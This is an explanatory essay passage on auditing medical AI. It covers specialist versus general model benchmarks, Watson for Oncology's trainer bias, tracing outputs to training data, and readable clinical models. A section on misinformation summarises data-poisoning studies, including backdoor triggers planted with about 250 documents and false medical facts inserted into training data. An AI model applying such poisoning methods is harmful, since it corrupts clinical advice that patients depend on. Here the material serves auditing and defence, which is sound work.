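Medical models from other developers have sometimes done worse than the models they were built on. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested two, an earlier 70-billion-parameter Meditron based on Llama 3.1 and a small Microsoft model named MediPhi. Each scored about half a point below its base model on the medical average. The older Meditron beat its base on all the question sets but did worse on HealthBench, so a developer who checked only exam scores would have thought the training had worked. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also cite Dorfner and colleagues (2025), who found that biomedical models often fail to beat their general-purpose base models on medical data they haven't seen.

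A pilot study of Dutch melanoma consultations had similar results. In *Measuring the practice of shared-decision making (OPTION12)*, Wit, Han and colleagues (2026) had five small open models score how far doctors involved patients in decisions. The three general models did better than the two medical ones, which invented content and failed to follow instructions. Even the best model's scores, from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, correlated only moderately with those of human experts (0.51). The study tested only five models, and they scored conversations rather than making clinical decisions. But the medical models' failure to follow instructions is what one would expect from the losses in the table above.

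*MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 452 difficult published cases with scans, laboratory results and other images, found a gain from medical training. Two of the medical models tested, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu, share a general base with 7 billion parameters, so comparing them with that base isolates what medical training added. On the 398 English cases, the base chose the right final diagnosis in 135, Lingshu in 147 and HuatuoGPT-Vision in 154. Qwen3-VL, a newer general model of almost the same size from the same family as the base, got 160. Medical training therefore added less than waiting for the next general release, and a curator who wants to keep the advantage has to repeat the work with each release.

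Chen and colleagues also report that medical models led in heart and lung cases, with 64.1% right against 60.0% for the large proprietary models. These percentages seem to come from a very small sample. Thirteen cases would produce them, with 25 out of 39 right for the three medical models and 39 out of 65 for the five proprietary ones. A larger multiple of thirteen would also fit, but the lead is too small to support a claim about specialties.

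The most favourable result comes from a vendor, John Snow Labs. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o with two of the company's own medical models on 500 test cases, newly written to avoid contamination. The doctors who judged the answers didn't know which model had produced them. They preferred the company's 8-billion-parameter model 45% to 92% more often than GPT-4o for factuality, relevance and conciseness, but the models were about equal on open-ended medical questions. These percentages are relative, so if doctors preferred GPT-4o in 25 cases out of 100, "92% more often" means they preferred the company's model in 48.

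But the company chose the tasks and trained the model that performed best. The study also didn't include the base model from which the small model was trained, so the results don't show how much of the advantage came from medical training. Still, an organization has its own conventions for summarizing records and extracting facts from them, and a small model could plausibly learn those conventions well.

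Images allow a cleaner comparison because several model families include a general model and a medical one of the same design. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, tested 18 models on 12 public datasets. Without adaptation, medical models tended to do better on the kinds of image they had trained on, though not consistently. The researchers then lightly adapted the general models. For diagnosis, for instance, they trained a simple classifier on a model's output and left the model's own parameters unchanged. After adaptation, the general models often matched or beat the best unadapted medical ones. When both kinds received the same adaptation and were tested on unfamiliar types of image, the general models frequently did as well or better.

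The light adaptation also used medical images, so these results don't show that medical data are useless. A hospital with a few good labelled examples of its own task may gain more from them than from broad medical training done by someone else. Fine-tuning seems to help most when the base model is weak or the task has a particular format, and it adds less with each new general model.

### Watson for Oncology

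Exam scores can't show whose opinion a curator has put into a model. IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known case in which this mattered. In 2012 IBM arranged for Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to train software that would recommend cancer treatments. For each patient, the software sorted treatments into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended), and the hospital's doctors taught it which treatments belonged in each category. It was not a language model like today's.

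*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that Scientific American reprinted, describes one training session. Three oncologists had to assign a colour to each treatment option for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. "There's a lack of evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist. They gave an answer anyway because the software required one.

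Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, called the result a "very unapologetic bias". He argued that where no trial exists, the next best guide is the experience of doctors who have treated thousands of patients. That's reasonable, and a doctor facing an unusual cancer might well want to know what Seidman would do. But buyers didn't always know that the recommendations rested on the trainers' experience. The head of thoracic oncology at a Florida hospital told patients that Watson was "a worldwide consultation". In fact, the software searched the literature only for articles to accompany a recommendation that its trainers had already determined. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, found that it recommended a drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, but cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

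STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) drew on presentations by Andrew Norden, then IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer. One or two doctors, fewer than even critics had assumed, had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using invented patients. They used 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and no statistician had helped to set these numbers. Some of Watson's recommendations departed from national guidelines. It suggested a regimen including bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against use in patients with severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this was a system test and that no real patient had received the advice. The documents mention no harm to patients, and IBM told Fortune (2018) that the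 account was not "accurate or timely".

The hospital also defended the invented cases, saying that old records show how doctors used to treat people and that standards change faster than records accumulate. The same argument supports Meditron's use of synthetic cases. Jonathan Chen of Stanford told STAT that he would want some validation that such cases represent reality. Neither project's published account provides this in any detail. Invented cases also go out of date. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed worldwide within a week, while updating Watson meant adding new literature and cases.

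Doctors outside the United States noticed Watson's New York preferences because their own were different. Oncologists at a Copenhagen hospital agreed with Watson in about a third of cases, complained that it put too much weight on American studies, and dropped the project. A South Korean study found that national insurance didn't cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Doctors in Taiwan expected to lower the drug doses it recommended. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites a review that found cost was the main reason for disagreement with Watson in China.

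Many hospitals reported high agreement with Watson, but the figure depends on which of its ratings count as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies. Among the 1,738 patients with complete data, the hospital team had chosen a treatment Watson marked green for 55%. The figure rises to 84% if orange treatments also count as agreement. For nearly 10%, the team had chosen a treatment Watson marked red. These figures don't measure who was right, because agreement studies don't track how patients fared. According to Norden's own presentation, the design of IBM's agreement studies made negative findings unlikely.

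At a hospital in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia, that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost 100% of the time, Scientific American reports. They may have gained more from Watson than anyone else, because without it generalists would have had to guess. They were also the doctors least able to notice when advice developed in Manhattan didn't suit their patients.

To expose the bias without losing the expertise, Norden proposed basing Watson on standard guidelines, adapting them to each country, and labeling Memorial Sloan Kettering's own approaches as such. A doctor in Copenhagen could then have seen which advice came from a guideline and which came from two doctors in New York. When STAT published the documents a year later, it couldn't establish whether IBM had done any of this.

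## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

Norden wanted Watson to label each piece of advice with its source. A language model can't easily do this, because training blends all its sources into the same parameters. To trace a piece of advice, an auditor has to know what text the model was trained on, how people and software processed that text beforehand, and which parts of it produced the answer. A developer can show what the text was by publishing it, and how it was processed by keeping good records. Identifying which parts produced an answer is an open research problem, even when all the data are public.

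### What developers disclose

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compare medical models on seven items, three for the base model and four for the medical adaptation. In the table, "synthesis" means the prompts, teacher model and filters used to produce any machine-written training text.

| Model | Base data | Base code | Base weights | Medical data | Synthesis | Medical code | Medical weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
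| Med-Gemini | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| MedGemma-27B | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| BioMistral | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The versions built on OLMo-2-32B and EuroLLM-22B also score seven out of seven. BioMistral's "yes" for medical data is doubtful, because an appendix to the same paper lists its data as closed. Its base model's undisclosed training data can't be the reason, since the appendix lists another model, Aloe Beta, as open even though its base model's data is also undisclosed.

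The paper lists the open-weight base models that earlier medical developers used: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. None of the companies that built these models disclosed the pre-training data. Even if a hospital fine-tunes one of them on perfectly documented notes, nobody outside the company that built the base model can examine the data used to pre-train it.

An open base model's training data can be inspected, but there is too much of it for anyone to read. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-32B learned from about 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading them at one document a second, day and night, would take about a century. The Meditron corpus, at 150 million tokens, is about 1/30,000 of that size. So even in a fully open medical model, experts helped choose only a tiny fraction of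 the training text.

The training data of the teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, are secret too, so it is a second source of material that auditors can't fully trace. The openness table has no column for the teacher's training data, so Apertus-70B-MeditronFO gets a tick in every column. If gpt-oss-120b learned an outdated dose from a web page and wrote it into a practice question, an auditor could find the question but couldn't trace the dose any further back.

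Tracing is even harder for the guideline questions, because the developers prompted the teacher model to explain each answer "without mentioning the guideline". That's sensible for an exam question, but a reader can connect the explanation to its guideline only if the developers stored the link separately. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues mention using teacher models with open training data as a possible next step.

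### One note's path to a training run

Publishing a dataset doesn't explain how its developers made it. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of standard records for this, called TeMLM. A datasheet describes a dataset, including which patients it covers, how the developers labelled it and what is missing. A model card describes a model's intended use, test results, known failures and the human oversight it needs. Datasheets and model cards are older than TeMLM, which adds clinical details such as how the developers removed patients' names.

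The third record is a provenance graph, which has three kinds of element: entities, such as files or trained models; activities, which are processing steps; and agents, the people or programs responsible for them. Links show which entities each activity used and which it produced, so an auditor can start at a finished model and work backwards.

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model to recognize blood clots in the lung, using the breathless woman's emergency note as one example. First, a program copies the note from the records system, and a log records the query, the time and any filters. De-identification software then removes her name and other identifying details, and the log records the software version and how many notes a person rechecked. Another program standardizes the text. A person or a rule then labels the note "clot" or "no clot", and the log records the labeling instructions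 and how any disagreements were settled.

Next, the hospital divides its patients into a training group and a test group. All the woman's notes must go in the same group, because otherwise the model could do well on the test partly by recognizing her. The training run is the last step, and its log entry records the settings, the exact version of the code and the resulting model files.

Most of these entries also include a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. An auditor can recompute the training file's hash and compare it with the one in the log to confirm that nobody has altered the file since the entry was made.

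The hash can't show whether the contents are true. Suppose the nurse typed "no recent travel" when the woman had just got off a long flight, which is a risk factor for clots. If the hospital hashes the note with that mistake in it, the check will pass until someone corrects the note, and then it will fail.

The same limitation applies to the forms. Imanov and colleagues measure completeness as follows:

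Completeness = mandatory fields filled in / mandatory fields in total

A field counts as filled in if it has any content and a version stamp. Under the proposal, developers should reach 100% completion before releasing a model. Linking the forms to logged events is intended to prevent "transparency theater", meaning detailed documentation that nobody verifies or updates.

The paper's own worked example shows how hard that is to avoid. It uses 498,000 invented notes, and the paper describes its model results as placeholders. It also gives the same figures for near-duplicate notes in two tables, with different meanings. In one table, 6.2% is the share of training notes that have a near-duplicate in the other sets, or about 21,600 notes. In the other, it is the share of test notes with a near-duplicate, or about 4,600. Either version would count as a completed field, and an auditor would have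 to rerun the search to find out which is right.

A label can be wrong even when its origin is recorded accurately. Hospitals often take diagnoses from billing codes, because the codes already exist and reading charts is slow. If the hospital treated the woman for a clot but billed her stay as heart failure, her note would be labelled "no clot", and training would push the model towards missing patients like her. The provenance graph would still correctly show which code produced the label. Imanov and colleagues ask developers to justify such labels and to plan to repeat the main experiments with other label definitions. I would add a check that takes less work, in which doctors read a random sample of charts and count how often the code is wrong.

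Patient privacy limits who can trace a model's behaviour to its training data. TeMLM divides the records into a public bundle, with summary statistics and hashes, and a private one that stays in the hospital. Nobody can recompute a note's hash without the note, so an outsider can inspect the design of the process but has to trust someone inside the hospital about the contents, as with Lang1's private notes. De-identification can also remove medically useful details, such as a patient's flight, if the software deletes every date and place.

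### Searching the corpus for the model's words

The most direct way to look for the source of a model's answer is to search the training data for the answer's wording. The Allen Institute for AI offers such a search to anyone using its OLMo models.

Liu and colleagues describe a tool that matches a model's answer to text in its training data. The tool's index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it. Each step of a search halves the range left to check, so finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps. For each point in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of words starting there that also appears verbatim in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual runs, about one for every 20 tokens, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by the distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

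Tracing took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens, on a machine with no graphics processors but 40 terabytes of fast storage. In a test with slightly earlier settings, a human expert rated the top document's relevance at 1.9 out of 3 on average.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. Suppose a model advises a doctor to "start anticoagulation before the scan". The same words might appear in a guideline, as a wrong option in an exam question, and in an online argument. The tool could return all three, but the model may have learned the advice mainly from documents that phrase it differently.

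Rewording is a serious problem for exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the Allen Institute's tool on computer code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because each new name broke up the match. Medicine has many synonyms, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which would presumably cause similar problems.

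Matches may also cluster in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran the search on OLMo's moral judgments and found 86% of the copied tokens in the model's reasoning and about 1% in the decision. Part of that difference must be because decisions are short. But an auditor of a triage tool cares most about a short output, "urgent" or "can wait", and those words appear in millions of documents.

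This kind of search requires the complete training data. Outsiders could build an index for OLMo-2-32B-MeditronFO because its base data and medical data are both public, but only Google could build one for MedGemma.

### Estimating what an example contributed

Influence functions are a way to look for causes. They estimate how a model's answer would change if its developers removed one training example and trained the model again. Doing this for real would take one training run per example, so the method uses a formula instead:

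Influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, z′ is the answer under investigation and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Multiplying the example's gradient by the inverse of H estimates the direction in which the parameters would shift without that example. Multiplying the result by the answer's gradient estimates how that shift would change the loss on the answer. Dividing by n, the number of training examples, gives the estimated effect of removing one example. A positive result means that the example supported the answer.

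Suppose a model with one parameter recommends the average of four recorded doses, 10, 10, 10 and 50 mg, which is 20 mg. Let the loss be half the squared error, which makes H equal to 1. For a patient who needs 10 mg, the influence of the 50 mg record is (20 − 10) × (20 − 50) = −300, or −75 after dividing by four. The minus sign correctly indicates that removing the record would reduce the loss. If we remove it and recompute the average, the model recommends 10 mg and the loss falls from 50 to 0. The estimated reduction of 75 is 50% larger than the true reduction because the formula extrapolates from the effect of a very small change in the record's weight.

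Language models pose worse problems for the formula, which assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop before that. The formula also considers one example at a time. If ten documents repeat the same wrong dose, removing any one of them may change very little, so all ten could look harmless.

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has 64 quintillion entries, too many to store or invert. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) replaced H with an approximation and compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers. They used this method, TrackStar, on an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its training data, which meant storing about 24 trillion numbers for 365 million passages.

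The computation needed for tracing rises in proportion to both model size and data size. On the same data, the 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 50 times as much as the smallest model in the study, which had 154 million parameters. By the same rule, OLMo-2-32B with its full training data would need over 100 times as much as the 8-billion-parameter model. Small models therefore have an advantage, provided that their training data are also fairly small and available.

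Chang and colleagues found that the training examples with the most influence on a model's answer often didn't state the relevant fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and checked how much more likely the right answer became. TrackStar found the most influential passages, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact. Many of the influential passages only reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common. In larger models, the influential passages were more likely to contain the fact.

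Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Under the Influence*. They trained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that linked two things, such as Paris and France. For facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present, they checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both things. For the model trained on Wikipedia, the most consistent method overall returned 19% that mentioned both and 66% that mentioned only one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods did better on grammar, reaching 86% for one construction.

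If the same happened in medicine, an auditor investigating a claim about two interacting drugs would mostly get sentences about one drug or the other. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each version only once, so a larger medical model could behave differently.

Their results also suggest that many facts don't have a single source. The Wikipedia model got about 660 of the tested facts right, and it still got about 400 of those right after the researchers removed the linking sentences and retrained it. Their filter may have missed some sentences, and some answers are easy to guess from general patterns. Still, removing the obvious source of a false medical claim from the training data may not stop a model from repeating the claim.

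Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their preferred account of where an output came from. An auditor can prevent this by naming the method before seeing any results.

Retraining without part of the data avoids the approximations, and it is practical for a small medical corpus. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report that fine-tuning Apertus-8B took 40 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Leaving out each of the eight public question sets in turn would therefore take about 320 GPU-hours. Leaving out each of the 601,519 examples in turn would take about 24 million, so the method is practical only for groups of examples. For comparison, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*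 (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions about grammar by retraining. A hospital could use the group method to find out which part of its own corpus made a model overcall emergencies, but not to trace what the base model had already learned.

### Small amounts of misinformation

Tracing matters most when some of the training data are wrong. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues put false medical statements into a popular training dataset (summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). NYU Langone reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to adversarial prompts. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't change, so a good score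 doesn't show that the training data were clean.

A bad exam result can mislead too. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about the spleen, and its score on a broad exam fell by 8.0 points. But a matching set of true statements lowered the score almost as much. The falsehoods accounted for only 0.2 points of the drop, and the rest seems to have come from ordinary forgetting during further training.

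Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger training corpus didn't dilute one kind of harm. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred weren't enough. In fine-tuning, too, the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the data. The behaviour depended on a trigger phrase and had nothing to do with medicine, so 250 isn't a safety threshold for documents containing wrong doses.

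General damage follows a different pattern. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the corrupted share of their training data grew. Their loss rose roughly as a power of that share, and the increase also depended on the model and the length of training. So more clean data may protect a model's overall quality without protecting it from one specific bad behaviour.

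Small corpora are easier for an auditor to check by reading a random sample. Suppose 250 bad documents are scattered through the 601,519 Meditron examples, and a reader would recognize any of them on sight. Reading about 7,200 examples at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would take a small team a few weeks. If the same 250 documents were among OLMo's 3.2 billion, the team would have to read about 38 million for the same chance.

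The advantage shrinks quickly if there are fewer bad examples. At Alber's proportion of 0.001%, the Meditron corpus would contain only six bad examples. The team would have to read about 236,000 examples, or 39% of the corpus, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. They would still not have checked any of the base model's data.

A single ordinary error in the training data may have little effect on a model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. With one document per fact, the model treated the falsehoods as true at a rate of 0.08. The rate rose to 0.28 with 100 documents per fact, and to only 0.32 with 500. Auditors of a medical corpus should therefore worry more about repeated errors than isolated ones. In the Meditron corpus, one outdated guideline could introduce the same mistake into all ten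 questions based on it. Catching the mistake would take less work by checking the guidelines than by checking the questions.

Asking a model directly about a false fact it has learned is a poor way to measure the damage. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a card in a guessing game. On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of cases, but also caused other mistakes. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, correct picks fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, while picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 percentage points. Later training on the true capitals corrected the direct answers but did not repair the picks in the game.

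This makes tracing harder, because a triage model that had learned something false about clots might send the woman to the waiting room for a reason that never mentions clots, leaving an auditor with no false sentence to search for. Alber and colleagues' proposed safeguard, as *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes it, has the same weakness, since it can only catch false statements. It compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, with roughly one false alarm in every five warnings. A hospital could use it without seeing any training data.

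## Reading the model itself

An auditor who can't access the training data may still be able to read the model. Reading NEWS2 takes a few minutes because the whole model is one chart. Nobody has managed to do this for a large language model. Several kinds of system are harder to read than NEWS2 but easier than a large language model, and some are decades old.

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. It consisted of several hundred if-then rules. One rule might link a microbe's shape, staining and growth to its likely identity, with a number for the strength of the link. When the program asked a doctor a question, the doctor could ask to see the rule behind it. An auditor could read every rule, although it's hard to predict from single rules what several hundred will do together.

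DXplain, a diagnosis program that Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s, is still in use. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) describes its knowledge base, which holds more than 2,680 disease profiles, more than 6,100 clinical findings and hundreds of thousands of data points linking them. The user picks findings from a fixed vocabulary and gets a ranked list of diagnoses. Clicking a diagnosis shows the findings that support it.

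Few people would read all of the hundreds of thousands of entries in a knowledge base, but they can look up the ones behind a mistake. DXplain missed a case of aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) in a patient who had had chest pain for three weeks. Its developers found that the knowledge base gave such a long history too much weight against that diagnosis. In another case, a disease profile lacked a finding that the patient had. An editor can correct either error without changing other entries.

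### The asthma rule

People wrote the rules in MYCIN. When a model learns its rules from hospital records, reading it can turn up things that nobody intended.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score from the patient's features. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not; 0.5 is chance.) A less accurate program in the same project learned rules that people could read, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

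That was true in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the predictions were meant to help decide who needed a hospital bed. A model that rated asthmatics as low-risk could have led doctors to send them home without the care that had made their risk low. More records of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the asthmatics in them would also have had intensive care.

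The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

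Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one feature, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the patient's score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. The algorithm learns the curves from the data, and the total works much like a NEWS2 score with finer steps.

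A baseline risk of about 10% corresponds to a score of −2.197. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a very low diastolic blood pressure can add 1. A patient with both would score −0.847, which is a 30% risk of death.

The asthma graph has only two values, and the one for patients with asthma is below zero. Suppose it is −0.3. If the patient above also has asthma, the estimated risk drops from 30% to 24%. An expert who sees this can set the term to zero, which returns the estimate to 30%, or change it to +0.3, which raises the estimate to 37%. Caruana and colleagues centred every term on zero, so removing one doesn't shift the predictions up or down overall.

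The data include too few asthmatics who went without intensive care to show which value is right. The expert has to use judgment, as Watson's trainers did, but here anyone can see the number the expert chose. The edit may also be incomplete, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are separate features in the dataset and their graphs may contain some of the same treatment effect. If the developers deleted the asthma column and retrained the model, those graphs could show more of that effect.

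### What a reader has to know

The asthma graph looks wrong only to someone who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the original project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier and more aggressive care, but they would want to investigate before editing the model's terms for these conditions.

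Interpreting the heart-rate graph required knowing how the data were recorded. The graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the dataset contained no heart rates in that range. Normal and unmeasured rates both appeared as 0, and together they covered 91% of patients. The jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 remain unexplained. Retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first, while the second could come from doctors treating the very old differently or from noise.

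Errors stand out when they contradict what doctors believe. If good treatment had made a very dangerous condition look only moderately dangerous, the graph would still point in the expected direction, and a reader might well accept it. The model also has no terms for factors that nobody recorded. The 1990s researchers worried that a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also received aggressive care. Pregnancy isn't among this dataset's 46 features, so any such effect would be hidden in other terms, such as those for age and sex.

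Even additive models get harder to read as they grow. The pneumonia model has 56 terms. A second model, which predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days, has 4,456, and reading them at a minute each would take about 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead examined three patients, showing the six terms that raised each patient's predicted risk the most. Such lists can explain a high prediction, but they would have missed the asthma problem, because terms that lower the predicted risk rank last.

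Caruana (2017) argued in a slide presentation that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, even if it reaches an AUROC of 0.95 in testing. An auditor could also have caught the asthma error without reading the model, by adding asthma to a patient's record and watching the neural network's estimate fall. But the auditor would have had to think of that test among thousands of possible ones. A readable model trained on the same data can help an auditor choose which tests to run.

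### Rudin's argument and its limits

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should stop relying on explanations of unreadable models when the stakes are high. She points out that such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees with the original 90% of the time misrepresents it in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

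An explanation model can also match the original model's predictions using different variables. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses. An explanation model could therefore predict the outputs fairly well from race, even if the original model never used race.

Rudin also worries about how people use unreadable scores. Suppose a nurse knows that the breathless woman has just got off a long flight. If the score is a black box, the nurse can't tell whether it already accounts for the flight or how far to raise the estimate. Models with many inputs are also more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use, needs more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 7%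 of forms with the seven entries of NEWS2.

Rudin argues that simple, readable models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. She calls the usual objection, that readable models must be less accurate, a myth. In her work on power failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

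The pneumonia results partly support her. On the dataset that Caruana and colleagues reanalysed, the additive model had an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.849 for the best unreadable method they tested. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a talk on the same work, adds that the additive model matched the project's old neural networks. For readmission, the additive model and the best unreadable method tied at about 0.78. But in the 1990s, choosing logistic regression could mean accepting an AUROC of 0.77 instead of 0.86, and a loss of that size also puts patients at risk.

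Rudin's argument is weaker for images and free text. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks developers can build in some interpretability without losing those gains. An additive model needs features that each mean something on their own, and a single pixel of an X-ray doesn't. Triage notes pose a similar problem, because someone has to turn their sentences into features before a readable model can use them. If a language model does this, the first step of the system is unreadable.

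### DXplain against two language models

Feldman and colleagues compared a readable system with two unreadable language models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 (both as of March 2024), on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. Three academic medical centres had supplied the cases more than 20 years earlier, and as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had published them. Each system had to list 25 possible diagnoses.

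The language models read the case text directly. For DXplain, three physicians marked up each case, and two of the researchers took the findings that at least two physicians had marked and translated them into the program's vocabulary. The physicians largely agreed on what the findings were, but not on which ones were relevant. In a sample of cases, all three agreed on only 20% of the findings that any of them considered relevant. The table shows how many of the 36 correct diagnoses each system listed, with DXplain receiving all the findings.

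| | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, without laboratory results | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| Listed, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and 36 cases are too few to rule out a real advantage for either kind of system. The researchers work at the laboratory that makes DXplain, and their program benefited from physicians' reading of the cases. Still, a program with roots in the 1980s kept up with GPT-4, which is a good result and evidence that readable systems are not hopeless at diagnosis.

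The language models in the study are now old, but newer ones didn't necessarily do well on such lists. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that 21 general models, tested on 29 cases during 2025, often handled the diagnostic process badly.

The systems also missed different cases. Counting every version of the input, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 27 of the 36 cases, and at least one of the language models found it in six of the other nine, so together they covered 33. Feldman and colleagues suggest using language models to find gaps in DXplain's knowledge base, and report early work in which a language model translated case notes into DXplain's vocabulary. With that setup, an auditor could read DXplain's reasoning from the findings onwards, but would have to check the translation against the original notes.

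### Why 8 billion parameters are too many to read

A language model with 8 billion parameters is small for a hospital's computing department. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. But a person reading one parameter a second, day and night, would need about 250 years to read them all. A model a tenth of the size would still take 25 years.

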